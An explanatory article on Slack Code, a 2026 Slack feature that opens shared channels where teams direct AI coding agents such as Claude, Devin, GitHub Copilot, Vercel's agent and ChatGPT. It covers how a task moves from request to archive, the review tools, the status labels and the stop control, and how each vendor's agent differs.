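# Slack Code: AI coding agents in shared Slack channels

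## What is Slack Code, and what came before it?

Slack Code is a feature of the workplace messaging app Slack that lets a team hand a programming task to an AI agent and follow the work together. When someone mentions the agent in a conversation, it opens a temporary channel for that task. Salesforce, which owns Slack, launched the feature on 20 August 2026 with five partners: Anthropic (whose agent is Claude), Cognition (Devin), GitHub (Copilot), Vercel (an agent under the company's own name) and OpenAI (ChatGPT). Slack provides the channel and the displays inside it, but the agents are the partners' products, and customers need their own access to them.

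Slack started with software teams because its own staff do engineering work every day, according to the launch post, *Slack Code* (Steigman and Bowman, 2026). The company also wants people who don't write code to use Slack Code. The main example in Salesforce's announcement of the same day, *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, is a product manager who spots a bug report and asks an agent for a fix. Slack suggests on its help page that teams could write a marketing plan or mark up a contract in the same way. *Salesforce introduces Slack Code to bring agentic team coding into the open* (Dotson, 2026), which draws on an interview with Slack's chief marketing officer, Ryan Gavin, reports that engineers will still need terminals and code editors for the harder work.

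### The basic terms, in one bug fix

Salesforce's example for the launch was a small bug. The label on a "Buy now" button was hard to read in dark mode, and customer support had passed on reports that the text almost disappeared on some devices.

Slack sorts a company's messages into channels, which are shared conversations about a project, team or subject. Suppose a complaint about a bug arrives in a channel that support and engineering share. Colleagues reply underneath it, and the message and its replies form a thread. Without an agent, an engineer would read the thread, open the code and look for the fault. A coding agent, which is an AI system that carries out a software task over many steps, can take over that work. It reads the code, changes it, runs it to see whether the change works, and reports back. A simpler chatbot would reply with a few lines of code and leave someone else to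 paste them in the right place.

The code for the button sits in a repository, the store that holds a project's files and their history, often on GitHub. The agent makes its change on a separate copy, so that nothing happens to the main code yet, and presents the result as a code diff, a view of the lines it has added, removed or changed. In Salesforce's example the diff is tiny. A darker purple replaces a brighter one as the button's background, and a second line does the same for the color the button takes when a pointer rests on it. (The example doesn't quite hang together: the write-up beside it blames the color of the label, which the diff leaves alone.)

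The next step is a pull request, a proposal to add these changes to the main code. An engineer reads the diff, perhaps tries a preview of the page, and then asks for corrections or accepts the request. Accepting it, called merging, adds the new colors to the main code. Customers see them once the company publishes the next version of its site.

A programmer can go through this whole sequence alone with an agent, without Slack. Most work with coding agents happens that way, according to *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026). Slack Code moves the steps from the request to the approval into a shared Slack channel, where colleagues can watch and interrupt.

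### Agents in threads, 2025 to mid-2026

Coding agents were available in Slack well before August 2026. OpenAI's Codex had a Slack integration in 2025, which Blockchain News listed as open to developers on several ChatGPT plans. By December 2025, GitHub Copilot could supply basic code snippets in Slack, and the code editor Cursor could help debug problems in a thread, according to eWEEK's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Code Integration With Slack* (2025).

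Claude Code's Slack integration launched on 8 December 2025. Until then, Claude in Slack had given only light help, such as writing a snippet or explaining a piece of code. TechCrunch's *Claude Code is coming to Slack* describes the new version as a beta, released as a research preview, that started a complete coding session when someone tagged Claude. Claude read the recent messages to work out which repository the request concerned, posted its progress in the thread, and finished with links for reviewing the work and opening a pull request. Colleagues could therefore read the request and the progress reports in Slack, but they had to follow a link to examine the code.

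GitHub worked on a different part of the process, recording the work to be done. On 30 March 2026 it updated its Slack app to create issues, which are programmers' entries for bugs and planned work. According to GitHub's *Create issues from Slack with Copilot*, a user mentions GitHub in a channel and describes the problem in ordinary language. The app then drafts an issue with a title, labels and a person responsible, splits it into smaller issues if needed, and takes corrections in a thread. GitHub presented this as an addition to its existing link between Slack and the Copilot coding agent, so that a team could record a task and assign it without leaving the conversation.

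Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, followed in the middle of 2026. Slack (2026) told developers in a newsletter written just before the 4 July holiday that Claude Tag had "just launched". People call the agent by mentioning Claude in a channel. It reads the conversation, does the work and posts the result where the whole team can see it. The newsletter notice already contained much of what Slack later said about Slack Code, including the term "multiplayer" for several people working with one agent at once.

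Slack Code had been expected. Constantin (2026), in *Slack Code puts Claude and ChatGPT in the same channel*, recalled a May report that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, wanted coding inside Slack next. Slack Code did not replace Claude Tag, which can now open a code channel when a user asks for one and can still answer in threads.

### What a thread could not hold

Slack says it built code channels because its own engineers needed more room to work with coding agents than a thread gave them. As they relied more on agents, Steigman and Bowman write, long exchanges made a thread "cramped and noisy". The engineers could move to a private browser tab, but then nobody else saw the work.

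Hernandez (2026) describes the difficulty more specifically in *Slack Code*, a post for developers published on 26 August. An agent with a real task investigates a fault, changes the code, shares a preview, receives objections and tries again. Slack's channel for such work keeps these steps in one session; otherwise, the agent would give a series of isolated responses. A colleague who arrives late can join the session without starting a new conversation and explaining everything to the agent again.

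A thread is a column of messages, which suits an answer but not forty changed lines of code. In a code channel, the agent can also publish artifacts for people to inspect. Slack listed four kinds in its developer announcement: code diffs, working previews of web pages, longer documents, and panels with buttons or structured data. The channel sends updates back to the message where the request began, so people in that conversation can keep track without reading every step. Slack still recommends a thread for quick questions.

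Teams could already open an ordinary channel for each task by hand, and some of the displays were not new. The newsletter that announced Claude Tag also announced that Slack could show web pages and formatted documents in a conversation. A code channel adds a view of the code diff, a status that shows whether the agent is working or waiting for someone, and an agent that opens, names and archives the channel. This is convenient for a team with many small tasks under way, but it is a smaller change than the launch material suggests.

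The complaint about threads is plausible, and Malte Ubl, Vercel's chief technology officer, makes the same one in Salesforce's announcement. He says a thread is fine for a short exchange, but work with an agent has become complex enough to need its own space. But Vercel is a launch partner, and neither Ubl nor Slack gives a figure for how often work in threads went wrong.

Slack also argues more broadly that people should work with agents in the open, because colleagues can then correct a wrong assumption early. It made this argument in the launch post of 20 August. Slack (2026) repeated it on 31 August in a monthly summary of new features, saying that AI "shouldn't be something you do alone in a tab". A later post for Dreamforce, Salesforce's yearly conference, made the similar point that coding becomes a team sport, according to the entry in Slack's *Product updates*.

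### Plans, price and rollout

Slack Code is available on any Slack plan at no extra charge, but Constantin says access to each partner's agent is a separate purchase. Salesforce says that "access to each partner agent is required", while Slack's help page says only that some agents may need a paid account. What a team pays therefore depends on which agent it chooses and what it already has. A company that subscribes to Devin, for example, can use it in a code channel at no further charge from Slack, but a company with no agent subscription may have no agent to use there. Salesforce adds that prices and packages can change and that availability may differ by region.

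An eligible plan did not guarantee access on the first day. Steigman and Bowman called Slack Code "live today" on 20 August, but at the end of that month Slack's help page still described the feature as "rolling out gradually". The summary of 31 August included a similar warning that a new feature might not have reached every workspace (a company's own area in Slack), depending on the rollout schedule, the Slack plan and any further license it needed.

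Developers waited longer for access to the programming interfaces through which an agent creates and runs a code channel. At launch only selected partners could use them, and Salesforce promised to open them to others soon. In preparation, Slack (2026) added support for code channels to its command-line tool for developers on 15 September. In October the company opened the interfaces to any custom agent, according to Slack's (2026) list of new features. Companies can now build their own agents for code channels, which was only planned in August.

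### Can a team use ChatGPT?

The launch material contradicts itself about whether ChatGPT was available at launch. Steigman and Bowman invite readers to open a code channel by mentioning Claude, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Vercel or ChatGPT, but a few paragraphs later they say that Slack Code is live for the first four and that ChatGPT "will be available soon". Salesforce's announcement lists ChatGPT among the agents that connect in "this release", without that caveat.

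Describing ChatGPT as "available soon" was accurate. Hernandez repeated the phrase six days after the launch. Nuñez, reporting on launch day, named the other four as the agents in Slack's new channels and mentioned OpenAI only in connection with a separate feature that helps teams add agents to Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT app in Slack*, from the start of August, describes its main Slack app as a one-to-one sidebar chat that other people in Slack cannot see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* covers a second app, which let a company build its own agent in ChatGPT and then place it in Slack channels, once an administrator had set up the connection. Even so, Slack's summary of 31 August again listed ChatGPT among the agents to tag, this time without "soon".

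On 29 September 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT available to ChatGPT Enterprise customers in Slack, where teams can mention it in a channel, and in Microsoft Teams, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). Holt (2026) reported the release the same day in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*. An administrator has to install the assistant and choose where it may be used. According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, the assistant does not answer people who have only guest access to Slack or work in channels that two companies share, which will matter to teams with outside contractors.

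By late November access had widened. The *ChatGPT* listing in the Slack Marketplace, the company's app store, offers the app to subscribers of ChatGPT Business as well as Enterprise. The app also includes coding. A team can discuss a technical decision and have ChatGPT carry it out on a remote computer in the cloud. Replies in a shared conversation stay in the thread.

The listing, OpenAI's guide and the release note of 29 September don't mention code channels. So in December 2026 a team with the right subscription can give ChatGPT programming work in a Slack thread, but the only evidence that ChatGPT will open a code channel is Slack's and Salesforce's announcements from August. A team choosing an agent for code channels should check the list of approved agents on Slack's help page for Slack Code before paying for a ChatGPT plan.

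## What happens in a code channel, from the request to the archive?

Once a workspace has a supported agent, a user can start a code channel with one message. Slack tells users to mention the agent in a channel or direct message, ask it to start a code channel, and describe the job. In the "Buy now" example, someone in the channel where support passed on the complaints would ask the agent to start a code channel and find out why the button's label disappears in dark mode.

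The agent's software then has Slack create a new channel, which the agent names after the request. In the picture of this job on Slack's product page, the channel is called #bug-button-darkmode. A link to the channel appears in the original conversation, and Slack lists the channel in a separate part of the sidebar. The channel also links back to the original request, as Hernandez explains, so someone who joins late can move between the two.

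Agents differ in when they open a channel. Hernandez writes that the agent decides when a task deserves one, and Slack advises developers to have the agent open a channel when a request "entails more work than a quick reply". In Cognition's launch demonstration, Devin moves a thread into a code channel once the task has grown. Claude Tag opens one only when a user asks. A person can also create a code channel by hand from the Agents & tools tab of the desktop app. Some agents would answer a request as small as changing two colors in the thread, so anyone who wants a channel for it may need to ask for one.

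Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's chief product officer, said in a September 2026 interview on the podcast Chain of Thought that a code channel draws its context from the conversation where someone called the agent. For the button, that would include the support reports and any screenshots posted with them. The agent's permissions determine what else it can read.

### Who can join, and who adds them?

The launch material suggests that a code channel adds the right colleagues automatically. Steigman and Bowman write that it "pulls in anyone on your team". At the launch event, a Slack marketing executive asked Spec, the company's in-house coding agent, for Halloween color themes. As the new channel opened, she said it had started to "bring all of the right people in", according to GoTranscript's *Slack Code Makes AI Coding a Shared Team Workflow (Full Transcript)*.

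Slack's help page gives more modest rules. Anyone can join a public code channel, and members of the originating conversation can join a private one. A member can then add other people or agents. DeLanghe described the same arrangement on Chain of Thought, saying that the originating channel gets an entry point through which anyone in that conversation can join the session. People therefore either join themselves or wait for a colleague to add them.

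The demonstrations mostly fit that description. Moments after the remark about the right people, the second presenter tagged the engineering lead by hand to check the technical approach. The presenter in Cognition's demonstration added a designer, and in Vercel's, a teammate joined a public channel on his own. Even in Salesforce's story about the product manager and the bug report, the product manager brings in the engineer.

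An agent's maker can do more than Slack does to bring in reviewers. Devin, still working in a thread, tagged the person responsible for the affected code and asked for a review. According to GoTranscript, Jeff Wang of Cognition hoped that in the future the agent would also find product owners and people who had met the bug before. A team that needs a particular reviewer to press the button should add that person itself.

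### The question and the diff

In Slack's illustration, the agent reads the code, reports that the text color is too light, and asks which color to use instead. A teammate, Zoe Maxwell, replies with the color codes for two darker purples. The agent makes the change and says it has finished.

This exchange explains why the diff doesn't match the diagnosis. The agent asked about the text, and Maxwell chose to darken the background behind it, which is a reasonable fix because legibility depends on the contrast between the two. Salesforce's write-up describes the old background as pink in one paragraph and yellow in the next, while the diff shows purple. The write-up also puts the contrast well below accepted thresholds, but by the standard formula for web accessibility, white text on the old purple has a contrast of about 5.7 to 1, above the usual minimum of 4.5 to 1 for normal text. The new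 purple gives about 11 to 1. The example is useful for seeing where things appear on the screen, but it isn't evidence of how well an agent diagnoses a fault.

The agent produces the diff, and Slack displays it. At the top, Slack names the two versions of the code being compared: "master", the main one, and "update-cta-button-color", the separate copy the agent worked on. Slack then lists the totals, which are three files changed, 12 lines added and nine removed. Below the totals, each old line appears directly above its replacement.

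### Previews, documents and other artifacts

People find the diff in a part of the code channel called Artifacts, which collects what the agent has made. Slack lists four types for users:

- Code, which is the diff.
- Canvas, a document that the agent writes and people can edit. In the button example it is a short record called "Fix: Button Darkmode".
- HTML view, which displays a live web page from the agent, such as a prototype or a presentation.
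- Files & links, a list of things that people have shared in the channel. The agent did not create these.

Unlike the list for developers, this one includes shared files and leaves out interactive panels. DeLanghe explained that the partners build what appears in the channel, so names and contents also vary by agent. One team may see a detailed dashboard beside its conversation, while another sees only a diff.

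The button example doesn't include a preview, but the Halloween demonstration does. The marketing executive could not tell from a row of color samples how the themes would look, so she asked Spec to show them in a mock-up of Slack. She disliked how one theme mixed green and orange and asked for more orange, and the agent updated the mock-up in the channel. A preview of the "Buy now" button could show it in light and dark mode side by side, which would help a designer more than two color codes.

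Such a mock-up is only a page that the agent has prepared, so it can look right when the real site does not, perhaps because another file overrides the new color. The presenters in the Halloween demonstration seem to have had this in mind, since they also opened a link to a test environment, where the theme ran in a working copy of Slack in a web browser. A careful reviewer of the button change would also want to see the actual shop page running the agent's version of the code.

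### Comments on single lines

A reviewer can comment on a single line of the diff without describing where it is. According to Slack's instructions, the reviewer opens the code view, moves to the line, clicks a plus button and writes a comment. Clicking Send puts the comment in the channel's ordinary message field, where the reviewer can still edit it. A second click posts it to the channel, where the agent and everyone else can read it.

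One line in the "Buy now" diff deserves such a comment. According to Salesforce's write-up, the button's background is the same in light and dark mode, so the new background will appear in both, although every complaint concerned dark mode. That may be fine, or the company's designers may want the old purple back for most customers. An engineer could ask about this on that line, and the agent could then write a rule that applies only in dark mode.

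Reviewers can send several comments to the channel as one message. They choose "Add to review" for each comment, then submit the set and send it. If they sent each comment separately, the agent might start changing the code while they were still reading. Slack's instructions don't mention copying the comments to the pull request on GitHub, so teams that keep their review history there may want to check what their agent does with them.

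### Quick actions and the pull request

A code channel can show quick actions, which are links to things the agent can do or to related pages, above the message field. Slack's examples are creating a pull request, opening the code in another tool, and reading help documentation. The agent's maker chooses the links. Hernandez suggests linking to an existing pull request or the agent's website, so that the work can continue when the people involved change.

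An agent can also offer slash commands, short instructions that a person types after a slash. In Vercel's demonstration, the presenter ran a command to carry out a fix, the agent proposed a plan, and the presenter approved it with a click. People can make requests in plain language too, as the presenters of the Halloween demonstration did when they asked Spec to open a pull request.

The merge can happen outside the channel, and whoever merges the change also decides whether the review was good enough. One of the Halloween presenters said she would ship the theme by merging the request on GitHub, though she did not do so on stage. Not everyone in a code channel will have the access to merge. Hernandez expects people without access to the development tools to comment on previews and help with decisions, while authorized teammates take the actions that need further credentials.

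### Done, dismissed or archived

According to the caption on Slack's product page, the agent finishes the button job by recording the fix in a canvas, sharing an update with the team and closing the channel. Slack's technical documentation shows that a person or an agent has to archive the channel, although Steigman and Bowman, like Salesforce, write that it "archives itself".

When an agent finishes, it can set its session's status to closed. This does not archive the channel, according to Slack's *agents.sessions.setStatus method*, a reference page for developers. The agent's maker must program its software to send a separate archive command, though the archiving looks automatic to a user. A user can also archive the channel, whatever the agent does.

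Once a code channel is archived, people can still read and search its messages, but nobody can add a message or give the agent another instruction. If a customer later reports that the button looks wrong on a tablet, the team can look up why Maxwell chose the new purple but has to do the follow-up work elsewhere.

A code channel can disappear from the sidebar without being archived. A user can dismiss it from their own sidebar by clicking a close icon, and Slack removes it automatically after seven days without activity. If the agent never sent the archive command, the channel can apparently still accept new messages after it disappears. Teams that want finished jobs closed to further instructions should check that their agent archives its channels, or archive them by hand.

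DeLanghe said on Chain of Thought that Slack users already have too many channels. She saw a benefit in tying each channel to one project, because the channel then has a natural end, which is a good time for the software to clear it away.

### What an agent's maker needs

Slack controls these actions through scopes, the named permissions that an app must hold. The code.channels:manage scope lets an agent create and manage code channels. It falls under a broader scope, assistant:write, as Hernandez explains. Slack adds assistant:write to any app whose maker declares it as an agent. An agent also needs chat:write, the scope for posting messages, to update its status. An administrator checking whether an app might open code channels should therefore look for either assistant:write or code.channels:manage.

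The commands are part of the programming interfaces (APIs) that only selected partners could use between the August launch and October. According to Releasebot's *Slack Developer Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Slack added nine commands for code channels to its toolkits for three programming languages on 30 September and 1 October, then announced to developers in general on 7 October that agents could create such channels.

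The names of the nine commands match the work in a channel fairly closely. One creates a channel and another archives it. Three manage the views, the displays beside the conversation, and two read and write the canvas. The remaining two set the slash commands and the channel's properties. The agent, not these commands, writes and tests the code.

In August, Slack's help page limited code channels to approved agents installed from the Slack Marketplace. That would have excluded an agent that a company builds only for itself, although Slack was already using Spec this way. The opening in October seems to have relaxed this condition, since the announcement doesn't include it. A developer who wants to offer an agent to other companies through the Marketplace still has to find users first, because in the autumn Slack stopped reviewing apps with fewer than 10 active workspaces and fewer than 20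 monthly users.

### Six statuses and four states

Slack shows a status for each code channel, so people can follow several jobs from the sidebar. Users see six statuses, but an agent's software can choose from only four states. Slack's *The next wave of Agent messaging experience* (2026) records that Slack introduced these states for agents generally on the day it launched Slack Code. The table lists the statuses and states, and its last column matches them based on their definitions, which are nearly the same.

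| Status | What it tells the user | Closest state |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The agent is producing a response or an artifact. | processing |
| Idle | The agent has stopped and is ready for another request. | active |
| Needs attention | The agent cannot continue until someone answers or acts. | suspended |
| Done | The work is complete. | closed |
| Inactive | The agent and the members have done nothing for a set time. | none |
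| Archived | People can read the channel but not write in it. | none (a separate command) |

The developers' term "active" is confusing because it describes an idle agent. When the agent asks Maxwell for a color, its software should report "suspended", and the channel should show that it needs attention. After Maxwell answers, the agent returns to "processing". When the diff is ready, the agent becomes "active" again in case someone wants a change, and finally "closed".

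Slack explains these states mostly for threads. *Agent sessions*, its main guide for developers, describes a session as belonging to a single thread in a channel or direct message. The reference page for the status command covers both threads and code channels. According to that page, a whole code channel is one session, which starts in the "active" state. To change the state, the agent's software sends a command that names the channel. Slack rejects the command if it also names a thread.

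Malte Ubl of Vercel told the launch audience that a code channel lets a team discuss design, architecture and performance in separate threads. Those threads share one status, so if the agent is waiting for a decision about the design, the sidebar cannot show that it has finished the performance work.

Several agents in one channel also share a status. Slack displays the most pressing state among them, in the order suspended, processing, active, closed. If a team asks a second agent to test the button on different phones while the first is waiting for Maxwell's color, the channel will show that it needs attention, but the sidebar won't show that the second agent is still running. If one agent has finished and the other is still working, the channel stays at "processing", so a user is unlikely to think that all the work is over.

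A session's status is accurate only if the agent reports it correctly. Slack reminds developers that an agent waiting for an answer is "suspended", not "active". This is easy to get wrong because when an agent finishes a reply it has been posting piece by piece in a thread, Slack sets the session to "active" unless the agent's software chooses another state. If that reply ends with a question, the agent could appear idle while it is waiting for an answer, and the team could keep waiting for a fix.

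### The one-hour timeout

A crashed agent cannot report that it has stopped, so according to Slack's guide, a session in the "processing" state changes to "active" automatically after one hour. An agent with a longer job can restart the hour as often as necessary by reporting "processing" again before it ends.

The one-hour limit applies to the status label. Slack doesn't describe sending the agent any command when the hour ends, so an agent that is still running presumably continues. If its maker forgot to restart the clock, a two-hour job would look idle halfway through. Someone might then give the agent a second task or mistake an unfinished diff for the final one. An agent that crashes after five minutes can appear to be working for another 55 minutes.

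Slack documents the one-hour timeout for threads. The reference page for code channels describes the same "processing" state but does not mention the one-hour limit. Both kinds of session use the same command, so the timeout may well apply to both, but a developer should test this before relying on it. A user can ask the agent in the channel whether it is still working.

### What the stop button stops

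Salesforce says anyone in a code channel can pause, redirect or stop an agent that goes off track. Slack's help page also describes a stop button in code channels. On the desktop app, a user moves the pointer over the "Working…" badge above the message field, clicks "Stop [agent name]" and can then type a new instruction. Slack calls this pausing, but its instructions don't include a resume button, so the user continues the old task by asking the agent to.

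Slack shows the button only if the agent's developer has subscribed to a notice called agent_session_stopped, which Slack sends when someone clicks the button. Without the subscription, Slack cannot pass on the request, so users see a sign that the agent is working but no button. Slack warns developers who leave the subscription out, but it sends the warning to their software, so people in the channel do not see it.

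In the thread version that Slack documents in detail, when someone clicks the button, Slack interrupts any message the agent is writing and sends the notice, which includes the name of the person who clicked. The agent's maker is responsible for having its software halt the work, clean up, confirm in the conversation that the agent has stopped, and change the status. Slack does not change the status itself, so the session can still show "Working" after a successful stop if the maker's software fails to update it.

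The opposite failure would be more serious. The agent works on a computer that Slack does not control, so if the maker's software handles the notice badly, the text on the screen could stop while the agent goes on editing files. Someone who sees the agent changing every purple button on the site when the team asked for one should click Stop, then wait for the agent's confirmation and check the diff. Slack's steps for developers include no way to reverse changes the agent has already made, and a pull request it opened before the click will probably still be there.

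Some of these details remain unconfirmed for code channels. Slack's help page confirms that they have a stop button, and the reference page lists the subscription condition for the status command they use. In its guide, however, Slack tells developers to stop the work for the thread identified in the sample notice. A code channel is a single session with no such thread, so a maker adapting an older agent must ensure that a stop request for the whole channel reaches the right job. A team can test this by pressing Stop halfway through a harmless task and checking whether the work also ends on the agent's own website, if it has one.

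## What does each coding agent do in a code channel?

Slack provides the channel, and each agent's maker decides where the code runs, what the team can see and who pays. Vercel's user guide has a section on code channels, and Cognition and GitHub describe them in announcements. Anthropic's main guide to Claude in Slack covers threads, so teams have to infer some of what Claude does in a code channel from what it does in a thread.

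### Claude Code or Claude Tag?

Anthropic has two coding products in Slack, which use the same engine and both respond to @Claude. Claude Code is the coding agent that programmers run in a terminal or on the web. Its Slack version, launched in December 2025, runs each session under the account of the person who asked. Claude Tag, launched on 23 June 2026, works under a shared identity that belongs to the customer's company. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) calls it the start of "an evolution of Claude Code".

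Whether Claude Tag or the earlier bot replies depends on the user's plan and the workspace. Anthropic keeps the earlier bot only for people on its individual Pro and Max plans, in workspaces that no organization has connected to Claude Tag. It retired the bot in connected workspaces on 5 October 2026.

According to Steigman and Bowman, Claude Tag opens the code channel, so a company that wants to use Claude this way should set up Claude Tag, which requires a Team or Enterprise plan. The launch coverage did not clearly distinguish Claude Tag from Claude Code. Salesforce listed them side by side, and Nuñez named Claude Code as the agent in the new channels.

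During setup, an owner of the company's Claude account pairs it with the Slack workspace, sets a monthly spending limit and adds Claude to channels. Colleagues can then give Claude work there without their own Claude accounts. The company pays by usage from a balance that the owner funds, according to Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*. A one-to-one direct message normally runs on the sender's own Claude account instead, so it can come out of a different budget.

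### How Claude handles a task

Claude works in a sandbox, an isolated, temporary computer in the cloud that starts without any of the team's code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag for Claude Code users*, Claude copies a repository into the sandbox when the request names one that an administrator has granted to the channel. Someone reporting the "Buy now" bug should therefore name the shop's repository. Claude follows the instructions that the team keeps in that repository but ignores settings on an engineer's own machine, so engineers who have customized Claude Code in their terminal may find that it behaves differently in Slack.

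For a longer task, Claude posts a checklist and ticks off items as it finishes them. According to Anthropic's *How it works*, Slack doesn't notify anyone when a message changes, so the conversation can look frozen while the work continues. Anyone in the conversation can redirect Claude with a new reply. Editing an old message works less well, because Claude receives a note about the edit but doesn't treat it as a new task. Deleting a thread's first message ends the session.

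Claude usually finishes a coding task with a draft pull request, which nobody can merge until someone marks it as ready. The pull request comes from Anthropic's GitHub app, not from the person who asked for the work, and Claude posts the link in Slack. In Salesforce's announcement, Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of Claude product, says the team can also see the code diff and a live HTML preview in a code channel. Claude archives the channel once the work is in place.

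A few minutes after Claude finishes its turn, Anthropic discards the sandbox, and the next message starts a new one. The conversation carries over, but unsaved files may be lost. For long tasks, Anthropic advises asking Claude to save its code to GitHub along the way.

Each thread normally has its own session and sandbox, but Slack treats a whole code channel as one session. Anthropic's guide doesn't explain whether two threads inside a code channel would share a sandbox, so a team that plans to split design and testing into separate threads should try it on a small task first.

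### Devin

People can call Devin by mentioning it or have it watch a channel. In a watched channel, Devin starts investigating when someone complains about, for example, errors from the billing service. It can later open a code channel if it judges the task large enough. A user can also ask for one or type !new, according to Cognition's *Devin's Slack Etiquette*.

When Devin first watched channels, it responded to a dozen messages about the same unreliable release by starting a dozen separate investigations. Cognition then gave each watched channel a long-running agent that keeps a list of open problems and checks every new message against it, though most messages need no response.

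Cognition also had to stop Devin from talking too much. It told Devin that "silence is your default" and attached a reminder to each thread message Devin reads. This didn't fully work because Cognition's software required Devin to report back before stopping. The company then removed that requirement in Slack. A user can now type "be quiet" to mute Devin in a thread until someone mentions it again. Cognition says people trusted Devin more once it spoke less, but offers no measurement.

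Devin is the host in a code channel, and members see a notice that it can see and respond to every message and file. The channel has a status label with a stop control, and a bar that links to Devin's pull requests and to its session on Cognition's service. Members can expand a progress message to see what Devin did. A separate tab collects the code diffs, plans, screenshots and videos.

### Cognition's demonstration

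Jeff Wang, Cognition's president of new enterprise, demonstrated Devin live in an interview that Nuñez reported. Someone described a broken feature in an engineering channel. Devin marked the message with an emoji, replied in the thread, investigated and opened a pull request. It also tagged Theo, who owned the affected code.

Devin has its own computer in the cloud, so it could open the application in Chrome and test the feature. The work then moved to a code channel. While Devin was still working, a designer shared a Figma design file, and Devin added the design to the feature. At the end, it posted the code changes with screenshots and a recording of the feature working.

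Cognition gives more detail in a written example with similar participants. Devin's session titles were cut off after about two words when every panel was open, because the code limited them to 140 pixels whenever one particular panel was open. Devin removed the limit and posted a 36-second video. One colleague then asked for the full title to appear on hover, and Theo asked for a minimum width on a nearby button. Devin added both to the same pull request, tested the page again on desktop and mobile, and posted a second video.

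A recording is more useful than a message saying that the tests passed, because a reviewer can see what the agent tested. But it covers only the case the agent recorded. For example, a video of the "Buy now" button in dark mode would not show that the color had also changed in light mode. Cognition also chose the tasks, so the demonstration shows how Devin is meant to work but not how often it succeeds.

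When the conversation stops, Devin's machine goes to sleep and keeps a snapshot of its state. If someone replies the next day, Devin continues with the same files and tools, whereas Claude would start a new sandbox. Keeping the snapshot could save time on a project that takes long to set up.

Cognition says its Free, Pro, Max and Teams plans include a quota and let customers buy credits as needed. Enterprise customers pay in "Agent Compute Units", at a rate set in their order form. The company's post on Slack doesn't name a minimum plan for code channels. A team that lets Devin watch a busy channel may want to monitor its quota, since Devin can start work there without a request.

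### GitHub Copilot

Slack users call on Copilot by mentioning @GitHub. On 21 August 2026, the day after Slack Code launched, GitHub announced a public preview that brings the abilities of Copilot's app and command-line tool into Slack. The March update let people record a bug by mentioning GitHub, and the preview lets them start a fix the same way.

Copilot reads the conversation and whatever it has permission to see on GitHub. It changes the code and checks the result in a cloud sandbox, then opens a pull request and posts the link. An engineer can continue from that pull request in a terminal, a code editor or the Copilot app. In a code channel, the team can also follow the agent's plan, read the diffs and look at HTML previews. GitHub says anyone who joins from the original thread can redirect or stop the agent.

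Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, showed an early version in the launch video, which GoTranscript transcribed. Customers of a fitness app saw that they were number zero on a class waiting list and thought they already had a place. Rodriguez reported this in Slack, and a colleague called Megan asked GitHub's agent to investigate. The agent opened a code channel, connected it to the repository and followed the calculation from the server to the customer's screen. Both the server and the app's offline version counted from zero, as programming languages often do, so the first person in the queue was number zero.

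Megan asked the agent to run the app and show the result. Rodriguez then asked it to show customers how many people were waiting, in case there were a hundred. The agent continued from the code it had already changed and opened a pull request, which Megan merged. The second request is the better argument for a shared channel, because Rodriguez could add to a task Megan had started without either of them explaining the bug again.

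The preview is open to organizations on Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise. An administrator must turn on the policy for the Copilot cloud agent. Someone must also install or upgrade GitHub's app for Slack, and users must link their GitHub accounts. Usage counts against the company's existing Copilot allowance, and any budget it has set for the cloud agent can also limit spending in Slack. Pull requests carry the name of the Copilot app, and a company can require an extra approval before anyone merges them.

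### Vercel's agent and the live preview

Vercel hosts websites and web applications, so its agent can examine how a site runs as well as its code. Users call it by mentioning @Vercel, and they sign in to Vercel the first time they use it. Vercel says the agent follows the conversation in a code channel and identifies which messages are meant for it, so users don't need to keep mentioning it. It posts relevant errors, logs and code diffs as it works.

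In Vercel's launch demonstration, the agent investigated a fault on the company's website and took a screenshot of it. Once the fix was ready, a colleague asked for a screenshot of the repaired page. Another tab showed that the automatic checks had passed. Finally, the agent wrote an incident report in the channel that the team could edit.

The repaired page was a preview deployment, a working copy of the site that Vercel builds from the changed code and hosts at a separate web address. Customers still see the old site. Steigman and Bowman write that the agent posts a link to the preview in the conversation so the team can try the result before it reaches users. Vercel adds that the tests have run and the preview is live by the time the pull request arrives.

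For the "Buy now" bug, a designer could therefore check the new color on the shop page itself instead of in an HTML mock-up. The preview might not catch a fault that appears only with real orders or heavy traffic.

Some companies let only authorized people open their previews, so a colleague without access to Vercel might be unable to use the preview link. When the agent needs to test a protected preview, it can create a temporary share link for its own browser, but this doesn't give the colleague access. According to Vercel, the agent withdraws the temporary link when it finishes, and if that fails, the link expires 15 minutes after the agent created it.

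Vercel gives conflicting accounts of whether pull requests need approval. In its launch notice, under the heading "Approve every change", Vercel says the agent drafts a plan and waits before it changes anything. But Vercel's *Slack* guide, updated on 18 September, says creating or updating a pull request needs no such approval. The guide is newer and more specific, so it is the better one to rely on. The agent should open a pull request only when someone asks for a fix or a pull request, or accepts its offer to make one. It tries to open the request in that person's name and otherwise uses Vercel's GitHub app. If both fail, the changed code can remain on GitHub without a pull request, and someone will have to look for it there.

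Vercel also limits who can stop the agent. Salesforce promises that anyone in a code channel can do it, but Vercel gives that power to the person who created the channel. In its later guide, Vercel says users can interrupt the agent by sending "@Vercel stop", but doesn't say whether this works for everyone in a code channel.

The agent is in public beta for customers on Vercel's Pro and Enterprise plans. A limited number of simple requests are free during the beta, and Vercel charges for other work on demand. The code must be in a repository linked to one of the team's Vercel projects, although the agent can copy any public repository. The agent doesn't respond in channels shared with another company.

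### ChatGPT

OpenAI's documents describe how ChatGPT works in Slack threads but not in code channels, so they don't explain what it would publish in a code channel or how it would hand over a pull request there.

ChatGPT may well work in a code channel as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did in the company's earlier Slack integration. OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025), published on 6 October, invited people to give Codex tasks from a channel or thread. According to Neowin's *OpenAI Codex hits general availability with new Slack integration* (2025), Codex worked out the context from the conversation, did the job in OpenAI's cloud and left the user to decide whether to merge the code.

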